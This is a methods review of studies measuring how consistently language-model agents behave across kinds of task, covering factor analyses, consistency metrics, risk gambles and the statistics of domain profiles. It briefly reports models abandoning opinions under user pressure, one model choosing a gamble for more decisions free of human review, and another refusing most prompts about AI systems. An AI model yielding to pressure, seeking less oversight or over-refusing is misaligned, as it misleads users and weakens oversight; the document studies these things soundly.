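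Factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together across models, reduced the 79 features to six factors. The first two describe actions and the other four describe writing:

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | High scorers | Low scorers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
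| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, DeepSeek V2.5 | GPT-5 Codex, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Responsible | Writes as if working with the reader ("we", "please") | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with words such as "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models are near the average |

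Some names imply more than the features measure. A model labelled "responsible" uses cooperative language but may not act responsibly, and one labelled "talkative" may not write more.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the factors depended on any one kind of task by removing each of the twelve task categories in turn and repeating the whole analysis. The two action factors reappeared almost unchanged every time, but the absolutist factor changed substantially without the software engineering tasks and had no counterpart without the dialogue tasks.

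This is good evidence that some behaviours carry over between tasks. However, just over half of the final trajectories come from two collections of runs on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks fall into six of the twelve categories. An agent may behave similarly on a science task and a security task partly because it does both through a command line. Consistency between command-line work and customer dialogue would be more convincing, but an average over all pairs of tasks can be high without it.

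The step labels are also weak. Zhao and colleagues compared them with one person's labels on 56 steps, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.30 overall. For planning and reasoning, the two labels behind the action factors, it was 0.22 and 0.14. The labelling model found planning in 22 steps, while the person found it in 11. Fifty-six steps are too few for precise estimates, but the planful factor could be very stable across tasks and still reflect a writing style that the model wrongly labels as planning.

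### Agents that repeat themselves only within a task

Zhao and colleagues tested whether differences between models persist across tasks. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, instead measured how similar each agent's trajectories are to one another. They used 9,191 attempts by six agents at software repair tasks and described each attempt with twelve features, such as the number of steps and the share of steps spent editing files.

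They trained a classifier to predict from these features whether an attempt would succeed. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the predicted chance of success, which gave every attempt a list of twelve contributions. Their Behavioral Consistency Metric is the average cosine similarity between these lists, not between the features themselves. It is 1 when the contributions are always in the same proportions and near 0 when they are unrelated.

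| Agent | Similarity across all attempts | Similarity within the same task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| Llama 405B | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| Llama 8B | 0.086 | 0.319 |

(The sixth agent, GPT-4o, had only four tasks with enough repeated attempts for the second column.)

Banerjee and Raichura conclude that the Llama agents are fairly reproducible when they retry a task but have no stable approach across tasks. If so, repeating one task would give a misleading impression of how such an agent works in general.

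The Claude 3.7 result suggests a problem with comparing the two columns. Attempts at the same task should normally be at least as similar as attempts at different tasks, but this agent's were less similar. The first column includes all tasks and the second only those with at least three attempts, so the columns cover different mixtures of tasks. This difference could also explain part of the Llama agents' gap. Calculating both figures on the same tasks would show whether it does.

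The classifier is another weak point. Its AUC is 0.690, so it scores a successful attempt above a failed one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Banerjee and Raichura used the twelve features instead of the SHAP values, similarity across attempts was between 0.28 and 0.54 for all six agents, and the large gap between the proprietary and Llama agents disappeared. They take this to mean that the SHAP values capture the relevant part of behaviour. But the gap could also come from how the classifier treats different agents, and they acknowledge not running the checks needed to rule this out.

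All three Llama agents also used the same scaffold, SWE-agent, so the study can't separate the models' effect from the scaffold's. The newest of the six models dates from February 2025. All the tasks were software repairs, so "across tasks" only means from one repair to another, which is a much smaller change than moving from repairing code to giving advice.

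## Are models steadier on mechanical tasks than on judgment tasks?

This question can be about averages or about spread. Averages differ if, for example, a model gives in to 5% of objections when it converts files and 40% when it gives advice. Spread differs if ten runs of one advice prompt vary more than ten runs of one file-conversion prompt. A model can show either difference without the other, at least on graded scores. Most of the published evidence is about averages, so it can't show whether spread differs.

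### Average behaviour changes with the kind of task

In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 20 behavioural patterns, including organization, financial risk-taking and yielding to pressure, in four roles, which they call registers. The model says what it would do itself, advises a user on everyday life, advises on how to handle a task, or carries out the task. There are 40 scenarios for each pattern in each register, making 3,200 in total, and every scenario offers two reasonable courses of action. In one, six bags of groceries are in a kitchen, and the model can either sort them now or leave them and dig things out as needed. The score for a pattern is the percentage of scenarios in which the model picks the option that shows more of it, and the 20 scores make up the model's profile.

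Within a register, profiles from random halves of the scenarios correlated at 0.933 on average. Between registers, the average correlation over nine open models was 0.76, with a range from 0.37 to 0.97. The two advice registers were the most alike (0.89), while the first-person and task registers were less alike (0.63). Measurement noise can't explain the drop, because by the Spearman–Brown formula two full measurements of an unchanged profile would correlate at about 0.96.

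On a typical pattern, a model's highest and lowest scores across the four registers differed by 23.4 percentage points, but this overstates the effect of register. With 40 scenarios, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points, so the highest and lowest of four such scores would differ by about 16 points on average even if register had no effect. For scores near 10%, the gap would be about 10 points.

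The 0.933 also needs care because it is a correlation across 20 patterns within one model, so it would be high even if all nine models had the same profile, for example if they were all responsible and none sought thrills. Also, Liu and colleagues had the scenarios written so that option A was always the riskier or less conscientious behaviour. A model that tended to answer B would score high on the seven patterns about conscientiousness and honesty and low on the other thirteen, in every half and every register. Swapping the options in half the scenarios would show how much this tendency affects the scores.

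The study's results apply only to averages, because the halves contain different scenarios rather than repeated runs of the same ones. The study also doesn't compare mechanical tasks with judgment tasks, because both options are defensible in all four registers, including task execution. The results therefore show that a model's role can change its behaviour within judgment tasks.

The registers do seem to have something in common. For each pattern, Liu and colleagues extracted a "behavioral mode axis", a direction in the model's internal activations that separates reasons for one behaviour from reasons for the other. They used only first-person scenarios to find these directions, then added or subtracted them while seven models answered new scenarios. This changed the rate of choosing the targeted option by 80 points in the first-person register and by 67 points in task execution. So one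 internal change can affect a behaviour in every register, although this doesn't show that models' ordinary differences between registers come from the same source.

The model gave different reasons for the same choice depending on how the researchers built the direction. With a direction taken from written reasons, it chose to leave the groceries in their bags and said that felt flexible and spontaneous. With one taken from final answers, it made the same choice but said it wasn't "in the mood" to unpack. A program that records only the choice would give both replies the same score.

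### Following format rules and holding an opinion

Jeong's *MTI* comes closer to the mechanical/judgment comparison. One of its tests asks for a reply that meets explicit constraints, such as exactly three sentences or no adjectives, and a program checks the result. Another asks a debatable question, such as whether remote work is more productive than office work, and then applies five turns of rising pressure, from polite disagreement to doubts about the model's competence. Both are meant to measure compliance. Across nine small instruction-tuned models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.002:

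| Model | Format rules followed | Opinion questions on which it changed its position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.947 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.931 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.901 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.893 | 70% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 0.870 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.840 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.829 | 30% |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 0.738 | 0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.681 | 70% |

Jeong calls the two "fully independent", but he acknowledges that the format scores cover a much narrower range than the opinion scores, which tends to lower a correlation. He replies that the format scores' standard deviation of about 0.09 is not negligible, and that a ceiling effect can't explain why Qwen3 was the best at following format rules and never changed its opinion. Two other models also never changed their opinions, which weakens the Qwen3 example. But the three models' format scores run from 0.738 to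 0.947, which covers most of the range and supports his view better than Qwen3 does alone.

A bigger problem is that there are only nine models, so the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.66 to 0.66. Leaving out SmolLM2 raises the correlation to 0.32, and leaving out Phi-4-mini instead lowers it to −0.25. The data are good evidence against using one score as a substitute for the other, but they don't establish that the two are independent.

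The two tests also measure different behaviours, counting sentences and defending an opinion, so a low correlation between them doesn't show that a single trait changes with the kind of task. A better test would measure the same behaviour on both kinds of task, for example by having a user object without evidence to a correctly converted date and then to a sensible piece of advice.

Even a model's resistance to a user seems to depend on what the user is pushing. Gemma 2 abandoned every opinion, but it kept 93% of its baseline quality when a question contained a false premise, such as the claim that Seoul is no longer the capital of South Korea. Qwen3 abandoned no opinions but kept only 81% of its baseline quality, the lowest figure among the nine models. Jeong ran everything at temperature zero and without repeats, so these results also describe averages.

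### Some models turn judgment tasks into calculations

The strongest evidence on averages comes from Mikaelson and colleagues, whose gambles were described earlier. A story about a risky medical treatment differs from a bare gamble in both its numbers and its subject, so they first offered each model plain numeric gambles of many sizes. They used the answers to predict how the model would treat any gamble with given numbers, then compared those predictions with the model's choices in 21 settings. Eight were token gambles that varied who would benefit and what the tokens would buy. The other thirteen were stories about topics such as pension investment, crop failure and an AI system's own autonomy.

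They describe each model by its level (how cautious it is on average), its domain sensitivity (how far a setting moves it from the prediction) and its transition (how suddenly it switches from the gamble to the sure payment). Every model except Qwen3-8B was at least slightly cautious on average, and Claude Opus 5 was considerably more cautious than the other frontier models.

Domain sensitivity has almost disappeared in four model families. The table gives the number of settings that moved each model clearly away from its prediction:

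| Older model | Settings | Newer model | Settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 |

In the one remaining setting, the pension investment, all three models became more cautious. Unlike the other two, Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than expected from the numbers in nine of the thirteen stories, especially those about its own autonomy, influence, energy and computing power. In one story, an AI system chooses between a guaranteed share of decisions it may make without human review and a gamble that gives it either 80 or 10 out of every 100. Claude Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, which averages 45, and argued that oversight catches errors it might not notice. Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 because the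 gamble's average was higher.

A researcher who tested only bare gambles would therefore predict GPT-5.6 Sol's choices in these stories quite well and Claude Opus 5's badly. The size of the gamble also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, but for gambles worth $10 million it gave up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid the risk.

Mikaelson and colleagues had two judge models read the written reasoning to find out why the newer models respond less to the story. Older models usually calculated the average payoff correctly too, but more often set it aside because of the story. Among replies that chose the higher average payoff, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6. The written reasoning is consistent with the models' choices, though it may not reflect how they decide.

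If this is right, whether a task calls for judgment depends partly on the model. Choosing a pension fund meets the definition of a judgment task, since a careful adviser could defend either option, but a model that just compares two averages is doing a mechanical task.

Refusals can leave gaps in a comparison between domains. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. It refused 70% of calls on stories about AI systems and 33% on stories about people. In the autonomy story, it refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. An average over the remaining answers would mostly describe the wordings that the model answered.

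### What repeated runs show about spread

The data on spread are better for more mechanical tasks. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, asked three models 993 exam questions about Scrum, a method of organizing software teams with a short official rulebook. They used three prompting styles and ran each combination of model and style five times. The exam tests ability, but the run-to-run variation in its scores is relevant to traits.

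The standard deviation of overall accuracy ranged from 0.100 to 0.583 percentage points, depending on the combination of model and prompt. Vilar and colleagues describe this as low variability, which is true of the total, but results on single questions may vary more because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The smallest standard deviation, for Gemini 3 Flash with a plain prompt, is about one question out of 993. If the uncertain questions were coin tosses, four of them would be enough to produce it. The largest, for GPT-5 mini when it had to cite the rulebook, is nearly six questions, which would take about 134 coin tosses.

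Answers can also be steady where the rules are ambiguous. One question is about where a team should record its most useful improvements after a review meeting. One passage of the rulebook supports the official answer, and a more specific passage supports a different one. All three models chose the answer supported by the more specific passage, probably because they all treated that passage as more relevant.

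Mikaelson and colleagues studied judgment tasks by comparing stories that state the consequence of a bad outcome, such as a bridge closing, with stories that leave the model to decide how bad the outcome is. Rewording the prompt moved the switching point by 0.01 to 0.06 of the scale in three stories with a stated consequence and by 0.15 to 0.24 in three open stories. They suggest that a stated consequence lets the model settle on one rule, whereas an open story makes it decide each time which considerations apply. That would also make responses to identical prompts vary more from run to run. The evidence for this is indirect because the experiment changed the wording, and it used only six stories.

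The transition results are closer to a measure of spread. A model that switches gradually takes the sure payment in some runs and the gamble in others over a range of amounts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did this in several of the 21 settings, while the other models did so rarely or never. However, the runs alternated which option came first, so a model that always took the first option at a certain amount would look undecided there, even though it answered each version of the prompt the same way every time.

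Comparing separate studies doesn't clearly show whether models are steadier on mechanical tasks than on judgment tasks. Over five runs, 17.5% of the deployment–task pairs in HEPTOOLBENCH, a mechanical benchmark, had mixed results, and at temperature 1.0 so did 19.4% of Larsen's prompts about harmful requests, which are closer to a judgment task. But the models, scoring and settings all differ. Nobody seems to have published a like-for-like comparison, which would run the same models several times on each prompt in both domains, with scorers whose errors are known.

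### Why near-perfect tasks look steady

Even a like-for-like comparison could mislead, because models usually score close to 100% on mechanical tasks, which leaves little room for their scores to vary. Suppose a model has some inclination to act correctly, each run adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the model acts correctly whenever the total is above zero. It then acts correctly 98% of the time with an inclination of 2.05 and 60% of the time with an inclination of 0.25. The noise is the same in both cases, but the standard deviation of the yes-or-no score, √(p(1 − p)) for a success rate p, is 0.14 in the first and 0.49 in the second.

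So the model looks three and a half times as steady on the easier task only because its inclination is further from the point where noise could change the result. The same happens when the rate is near zero, so a model that almost never gives way over a file format will have a tiny variance there, however noisy it is.

One remedy is to compare domains in which the behaviour is about equally common. The matching has to be on the average over many prompts. Matching prompt by prompt would make the comparison pointless, since two yes-or-no prompts with the same rate always have the same variance. If the rate on each prompt is p and the average rate is P, then

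P(1 − P) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between prompts

The first term on the right is the run-to-run variance. Suppose a model gives way 60% of the time in each of two domains, so the total variance is 0.24 in both. In the first domain, it gives way with probability 0.6 on every prompt, so all of the variance is run-to-run. In the second, it always gives way on 60% of prompts and never on the rest, so none of the variance is run-to-run. The model is steadier in the second domain, even though its average rate is the same in both.

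Dividing the run-to-run part by the total also gives a rough correction when the averages don't match. For GPT-5 mini with the rulebook prompt, which had an accuracy of 92.39%, the share is about 48%. For Gemini 3 Flash with the plain prompt, it is at most 4%. Both totals looked stable, but GPT-5 mini was much less settled on individual questions. (Five runs give only rough estimates, and these are the two extremes of nine combinations.)

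The other remedy is to estimate the noise on the underlying scale by varying something that changes the inclination by known amounts, as Mikaelson and colleagues did with the sure payment. Repeating one yes-or-no prompt isn't enough, because a rate of 98% could come from a strong inclination with a lot of noise or a weaker one with little. When the payment varies, a model with less noise shows a steeper change in how often it takes the payment. Suppose two models both switch to the sure payment at 10 tokens, with noise equivalent to 0.5 tokens in one and 2 tokens in the other. Offered 11 tokens, the first takes the sure payment 98% of the time and the second 69%.

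To study readiness to give way, the researcher could vary the strength of the user's case, from a bare objection to convincing proof, and measure how quickly the model gives way more often in each domain. Each level of strength would need to be equivalent in both domains. A weak argument about a date format may be easier to recognize than a weak argument about a career change, so a steeper curve for file conversion could reflect a difference in the arguments rather than in the model's noise.

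### When variation between situations is itself stable

A model whose average differs between domains is not necessarily inconsistent. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argue that people have stable patterns in how their behaviour varies across situations, which they call if–then profiles. They drew on records of children's behaviour, such as verbal aggression, in several recurring situations at a summer camp.

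The researchers tested whether the profiles were more than chance by comparing each child's pattern on one set of occasions with their pattern on another. They first expressed each child's behaviour relative to the norm for each situation. Otherwise, the profiles would look stable merely because teasing provokes most children more than praise does.

Studies of models also need to subtract the average model's rate for each task. Suppose models on average give way 10% of the time in file conversion and 40% in advice. A model with those same rates has a repeatable profile, but not a distinctive one. A model that gives way 25% of the time in both does so more than usual on files and less than usual on advice. If fresh prompts and runs show the same pattern, that model has an if–then profile of its own. Liu and colleagues' correlations don't subtract the average, so they can't distinguish these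 two cases.

Employers encountered a similar problem in assessment centres, where job candidates do exercises such as a group discussion, a role play and sorting through paperwork. Assessors rate each candidate on dimensions such as leadership and planning in every exercise. In 1982, Paul Sackett and George Dreher examined ratings from three organizations and found that ratings of different dimensions in the same exercise tended to agree more closely than ratings of the same dimension in different exercises. Psychologists call this the exercise effect.

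One explanation is that assessors form a general impression of a candidate during an exercise and let it influence all their ratings for that exercise. Another, which Charles Lance and colleagues argued for in 2000, is that people really do perform better in some exercises than in others. Averaging over exercises removes an error if the first explanation is right, but discards information about where each person performs well if the second is.

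If one judge model scores caution, deference and bluntness from the same reply, its general impression of the reply may raise or lower all three scores. Researchers can test for this fairly easily by giving each axis to a different judge and checking whether scores on different axes within a domain still agree more closely than scores on one axis across domains. If they do, the domain is affecting the model's behaviour and not just the ratings.

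### Where does code review belong?

The division between mechanical and judgment tasks works less well for tasks that contain both. In code review, a model reads a proposed change to a program and decides what the author should fix. That involves several decisions:

| Decision | Do explicit rules fix the answer? | Can a program check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the change follow the team's formatting rules? | Yes | Yes |
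| Does the code fail when a list is empty? | Yes, if the specification covers it | Yes, with the right test |
| Is the fault serious enough to block the release? | Usually not | No |
| Is a simpler design worth a week's delay? | No | No |

Finding a fault is hard to classify as a mechanical task or a judgment task, because a program can confirm the fault afterwards but the reviewer has no rule for where to look. A model may notice different faults across ten runs, so its reviews can vary a lot even though every comment is either right or wrong. A task can have checkable answers without a fixed procedure, and only a fixed procedure gives much reason to expect steady behaviour.

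A single trait score for code review would mix these decisions together. Suppose the code's author replies "I think this is fine" to every comment. A model that withdraws a comment about a failing test has given way on a fact, while one that withdraws a comment about the design may just accept that the author knows the project better. If a model withdraws test comments in 2% of runs and design comments in 50%, a test with equal numbers of each would give an overall rate of 26%. That figure describes neither behaviour and would change with the proportion of design comments.

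It therefore makes more sense to classify individual decisions as mechanical or judgment than to classify whole tasks. Instructions can still move a decision from one domain to the other. Deciding whether to block a release is a judgment, but it becomes partly mechanical if the team adds "block any change that breaks an existing test" to the system prompt. Researchers should also sort the decisions before looking at the scores, for instance by asking several experienced reviewers to make each decision independently and checking how often they agree. Sorting them afterwards by how much the model varied would make mechanical tasks look steadier by definition.

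## How is a domain profile built, and when is it worth reporting?

A domain profile gives a model a separate score on each axis for each kind of task, along with the spread and uncertainty of that score. Building one takes six steps:

1. Write down the claim and define the domains before collecting any data. "This model objects to instructions more often on judgment tasks than on mechanical tasks" is specific enough to test.
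2. Sample several dozen items for each domain, from records of real use if possible, and set some aside as held-out items.
3. Run each item several times in fresh conversations, with the same model version, system prompt and sampling settings in every domain.
4. Score every run with a scorer whose error rate is known in each domain.
5. Estimate the average, the spread and a 95% interval for each axis and domain.
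6. Run the held-out items and check whether the scores and the gaps between them hold up.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher measures how often a model follows instructions without objecting in two domains. Mechanical tasks include converting dates to an unusual format, and judgment tasks include recommending a supplier after reading only one quote. Each domain has 40 items, and each item is run five times. The model complies without objecting in 95% of runs on mechanical tasks and 45% on judgment tasks.

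With equal weights, the overall score is 0.70. But if judgment tasks make up 80% of a company's use, the company should expect a score of (0.2 × 0.95) + (0.8 × 0.45) = 0.55.

The domains also differ in how well one run predicts the next. If the model complies at the same rate p on every item in a domain, two runs of an item agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 91% for mechanical tasks and 51% for judgment tasks, so one run of a judgment item is almost useless for predicting the next.

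Real items differ from one another. Suppose the compliance rates of the judgment items have a standard deviation of 0.3 around their average of 0.45. The total variance of 0.2475 then splits into 0.09 between items and 0.1575 between runs, and two runs of the same item agree 69% of the time. The standard error of the domain score is

SE = √((variance between items + variance between runs/runs per item)/number of items)

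which is √((0.09 + 0.1575/5)/40) = 0.055. The 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.56. A researcher who treated the 200 runs as independent would get an interval from 0.38 to 0.52, which is too narrow because five runs of one item share whatever is peculiar about that item.

If the mechanical items' rates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error for that domain is 0.021. The gap of 0.50 between the domains then has a standard error of 0.059, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

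### Why a profile can be mostly noise

Most gaps are smaller than 0.50, and people often want to know how one model's gap differs from those of other models, which is harder to determine. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of what the two scores have in common but keeps the errors of both.

Suppose the two domain scores are equally variable across models, with a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8. Each score then has an error variance of 0.2. If the scores correlate at r, their difference has a variance of 2 − 2r, of which 0.4 is error, so

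reliability of the difference = (2 − 2r − 0.4)/(2 − 2r) = (0.8 − r)/(1 − r)

If the domains correlate at 0.3, the reliability of the difference is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. If they correlate at 0.7, it is only 0.1/0.3 = 0.33, so about two-thirds of the variance in the difference between two fairly reliable scores is noise. The better a trait carries over from one domain to another, the higher the correlation and the less reliable any profile of that trait.

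Exam boards have the same problem when they report marks for separate subjects. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, split part of an exam for trainee primary teachers into three short forms, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. They picked out the 373 people who scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science on the first form. Only 49% and 50% of these people scored higher in science than in mathematics on the other two forms. Mathematics marks were higher on average, so the first form carried some information, but it would have been a poor basis for telling people which subject they were better at.

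A researcher who has tested enough models can run the same check by calculating each model's gap between domains on the main items and again on the held-out items. The correlation between the two sets of gaps shows how much of the profile repeats.

### When does a domain score add anything to the total?

The statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a test in 2008 for whether a domain score is worth reporting, and Sinharay and colleagues explain how it works. A model's true domain score is the average it would get over endless items and runs in that domain. A researcher can predict it from either the observed domain score or the observed total over all domains. Under Haberman's test, the domain score is worth reporting only if it predicts the true domain score better than the total does.

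The test measures each predictor by how far it reduces the squared error, compared with guessing the group average for every model:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction/variance of the true domain scores)

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) for the domain score equals that score's reliability. For the total score, the PRMSE equals the total's reliability multiplied by the squared correlation between the true domain score and the true total.

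In the example with two equally variable domains, the domain score has a PRMSE of 0.80. If the domains correlate at 0.3, the total has a PRMSE of 0.58, so the domain score is worth reporting. If they correlate at 0.7, the total has a PRMSE of 0.83 and predicts the model's behaviour in the domain better than the domain score does, because it uses twice as much data and the two domains measure nearly the same thing.

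Many exams have subject scores that fail this test. The full teachers' exam had 30 questions in each of four subjects, and only mathematics passed, with 0.85 for its own score against 0.76 for the total. In science, the total did better, with 0.79 against 0.72 for the subject score. Extra questions don't always help. In a school reading test, a 55-question vocabulary score had a reliability of 0.85, but the total predicted true vocabulary slightly better, at 0.87, because the true scores were almost perfectly correlated. Sinharay and colleagues report that 16 of 25 exams in one survey had no subject score that passed. Simulations in the same survey suggested that, to pass, a score needs roughly 20 questions and a true correlation with the other scores below about 0.85.

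Those limits come from exams and are only a rough guide for language models. Trait researchers may do better than exam boards, because traits can be narrower than school subjects. Sinharay and colleagues note that the 30 subscales of one human personality questionnaire had an average reliability of 0.75 with only eight items each.

Haberman's test concerns differences between models, so domain scores can fail it even when every model behaves differently across domains. Suppose every model's compliance rate is about 0.50 lower on judgment tasks than on mechanical ones. A model's total score and the average gap would then predict its judgment score well, so the separate domain scores would fail the test. Users would still need to know about the gap, so in that case it makes sense to publish one score per model and the average for each domain across models.

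The test also needs far more models than most studies include. Sinharay and colleagues had data from several thousand people. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.7 between domains has a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.92, which includes both a clear pass and a clear failure. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's approach doesn't account for this sampling error. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to apply standard statistical tests to the comparison, but with ten models the results would often be inconclusive. A researcher with inconclusive results can still report each domain score with its interval, but shouldn't claim that the models have distinct profiles.

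There is also a limit to how much a domain score can improve predictions of something else, such as user complaints. *Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008) proves that using the domain score alongside the total raises the share of variance explained by at most the reliability of the part of the domain score that the total doesn't predict. With two equally variable domains, that part is half the difference between their scores, so the limit is 0.33 or 0.71 in the two cases above.

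### Pulling noisy scores towards the average

Suppose a model scores 0.9 in a domain where the average model scores 0.6 and the scores have a reliability of 0.5. Half the variance between scores is then error, and a model with an unusually high score has probably benefited from some of it. The best linear estimate of the true score is

estimate = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

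which gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It reduces the average error over many models, but it underrates a model that really is exceptional, so a report should give the observed score too.

A model's scores in other domains can improve the estimate further. In the example where two domains have reliabilities of 0.8 and correlate at 0.7, the best estimate for judgment tasks is the group average plus 0.61 times the model's deviation from average on judgment tasks and 0.27 times its deviation on mechanical tasks. This estimate has a PRMSE of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the domain score alone and 0.83 for the total alone. The gain was larger in the teachers' exam, where a weighted average of the science score and the total had a PRMSE of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for the science score and 0.79 for the total. Sinharay and colleagues recommend considering such averages,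 though they acknowledge that the public may dislike a reading score that depends partly on writing.

A hierarchical model extends this by estimating the group average, the differences between models and the run-to-run noise together. It can then shrink each score by a different amount. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026), which applies the method to rankings of machine-learning techniques, gives the weight on the observed average as

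λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²/R)

Here τ² is the variance of true scores between the things being ranked, σ² is the run variance of the one being estimated, and R is its number of runs. (The paper's formula is equivalent.) Suppose two language models both average 0.9 on a graded axis over five runs, the group average is 0.6 and τ² is 0.01. If the first model has a run variance of 0.05, its λ is 0.5 and its estimate is 0.75. If the second is steadier, with a run variance of 0.01, its λ is 0.83 and its estimate is 0.85. Despite the equal observed scores, the steadier model has an 89% probability of having the higher true score, provided that the variances are known and true scores are normally distributed around the group average.

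Researchers have begun to use hierarchical models in AI evaluation. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests a rule for ending evaluations early by comparing the results up to the point where the rule would have stopped with the results of 2,000 trials. It pools these comparisons across test conditions using HiBayES, a hierarchical Bayesian framework, so that evidence from other conditions can help settle a comparison that is inconclusive by itself. A trait researcher could pool results across domains in the same way.

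Pooling helps only if the models are grouped sensibly. If most models in a study are small and compliant, shrinkage will make a large, less compliant model look more compliant than it is.

### Choosing domains after seeing the scores

A researcher can always find domains that differ by looking for them in the results. Suppose a model's true compliance rate is 0.7 on each of 40 items, and the researcher runs each item five times. Sorting the items by score and splitting them in half gives one group that averages about 0.87 and another about 0.53. The researcher may then find a description that fits most of the higher-scoring items and call them a domain, even though the whole gap is noise.

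Fixing the domains in advance prevents this. A pattern found later can still be worth following up, but it has to be tested on new items, not on repeated runs of the old ones.

Domains chosen in advance can also turn out not to be distinct. Sinharay and colleagues describe a test of computer literacy for which a committee of experts had identified seven areas of performance. The data showed only one underlying factor, so the test reports a single score.

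### Too many comparisons

Profiling two models on ten axes each requires twenty comparisons between mechanical and judgment tasks. If the comparisons were independent and none of the true scores differed, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one "significant" gap at the 5% level.

Holm's method corrects for making many comparisons at once. The researcher calculates a p-value for each comparison, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no true difference. With twenty comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Mikaelson and colleagues used this method to test whether models became more cautious when the tokens in a gamble stood for something, such as computing power or money. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 survived the correction, and 18 of those were shifts towards caution. When they built their risk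 profiles, they also disregarded any shift smaller than half a step in the sure payment, so that a tiny but statistically clear difference would not count as a change in behaviour.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends the rougher rule of declaring a difference only when two intervals don't overlap. For two independent scores with equally wide 95% intervals, this amounts to testing at about the 0.6% level. That gives some protection against false positives when there are many comparisons, but it will miss real differences in a study with only one or two comparisons.

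### What a profile costs

A profile of five axes in four domains takes 4,000 runs per model if each axis has its own 40 items in each domain and each item is run five times. The number of runs in published profiles varies widely. Jeong used about 193 runs per model for four axes at temperature zero, while Mikaelson and colleagues made about 18,000 calls to each of two Claude models to study attitudes to risk alone.

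The easiest way to reduce the work is to use fewer domains. Two are often enough to test a claim, and a researcher can merge domains that turn out to be highly correlated, as Sinharay and colleagues suggest for exam scores. A researcher can also score several axes from the same reply, as long as the scorer rates them separately.

*Don't Pass@k* proposes adding runs only until an interval reaches a width chosen in advance. This works for a fixed set of items, but adding runs does little to reduce the uncertainty in a claim about a whole domain. In the invented example, unlimited runs of the same 40 judgment items would reduce the standard error only from 0.055 to 0.047, whereas doubling the number of items would reduce it to 0.039.

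*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), which studies how to select small subsets of ability benchmarks, warns that a subset can reproduce the overall score almost perfectly while misjudging every category, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Anyone who shortens a test should therefore compare the short and long versions within each domain. The number of items needed may also differ between domains. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* cites a 2019 study of automated essay scoring in which reaching a reliability of 0.90 took two prompts per genre for most writers but four or five for struggling writers.

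### Labels that hide uncertainty

Jeong also condenses each model's profile into a four-letter code, similar to a Myers–Briggs type. FGST, for example, stands for fluid, guided, solitary and tough, and a dash marks a score in the middle range. A code is easy to remember, but two models with nearly the same score can get different letters. Jeong set the cut-offs using the same ten models he then classified, and he reports that moving them by 0.05 would reclassify two or three models. He therefore calls the cut-offs provisional.

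The published codes don't always follow the cut-offs. A sociality score between 0.15 and 0.25 should get a dash, but Mistral (0.18) and Phi-4-mini (0.22) both get an S. Gemma 2 has an A for a reactivity score in the middle range. Jeong cites the identical codes of Mistral and the much smaller SmolLM2 as evidence that temperament doesn't depend on size, but the codes would differ under his cut-offs.

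The letters also don't show sampling error. The rates at which models abandoned their opinions are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests that each rate is based on about ten questions. If so, Mistral's rate of 0.70 has a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.93, which covers most of the middle range as well as the range for "guided".

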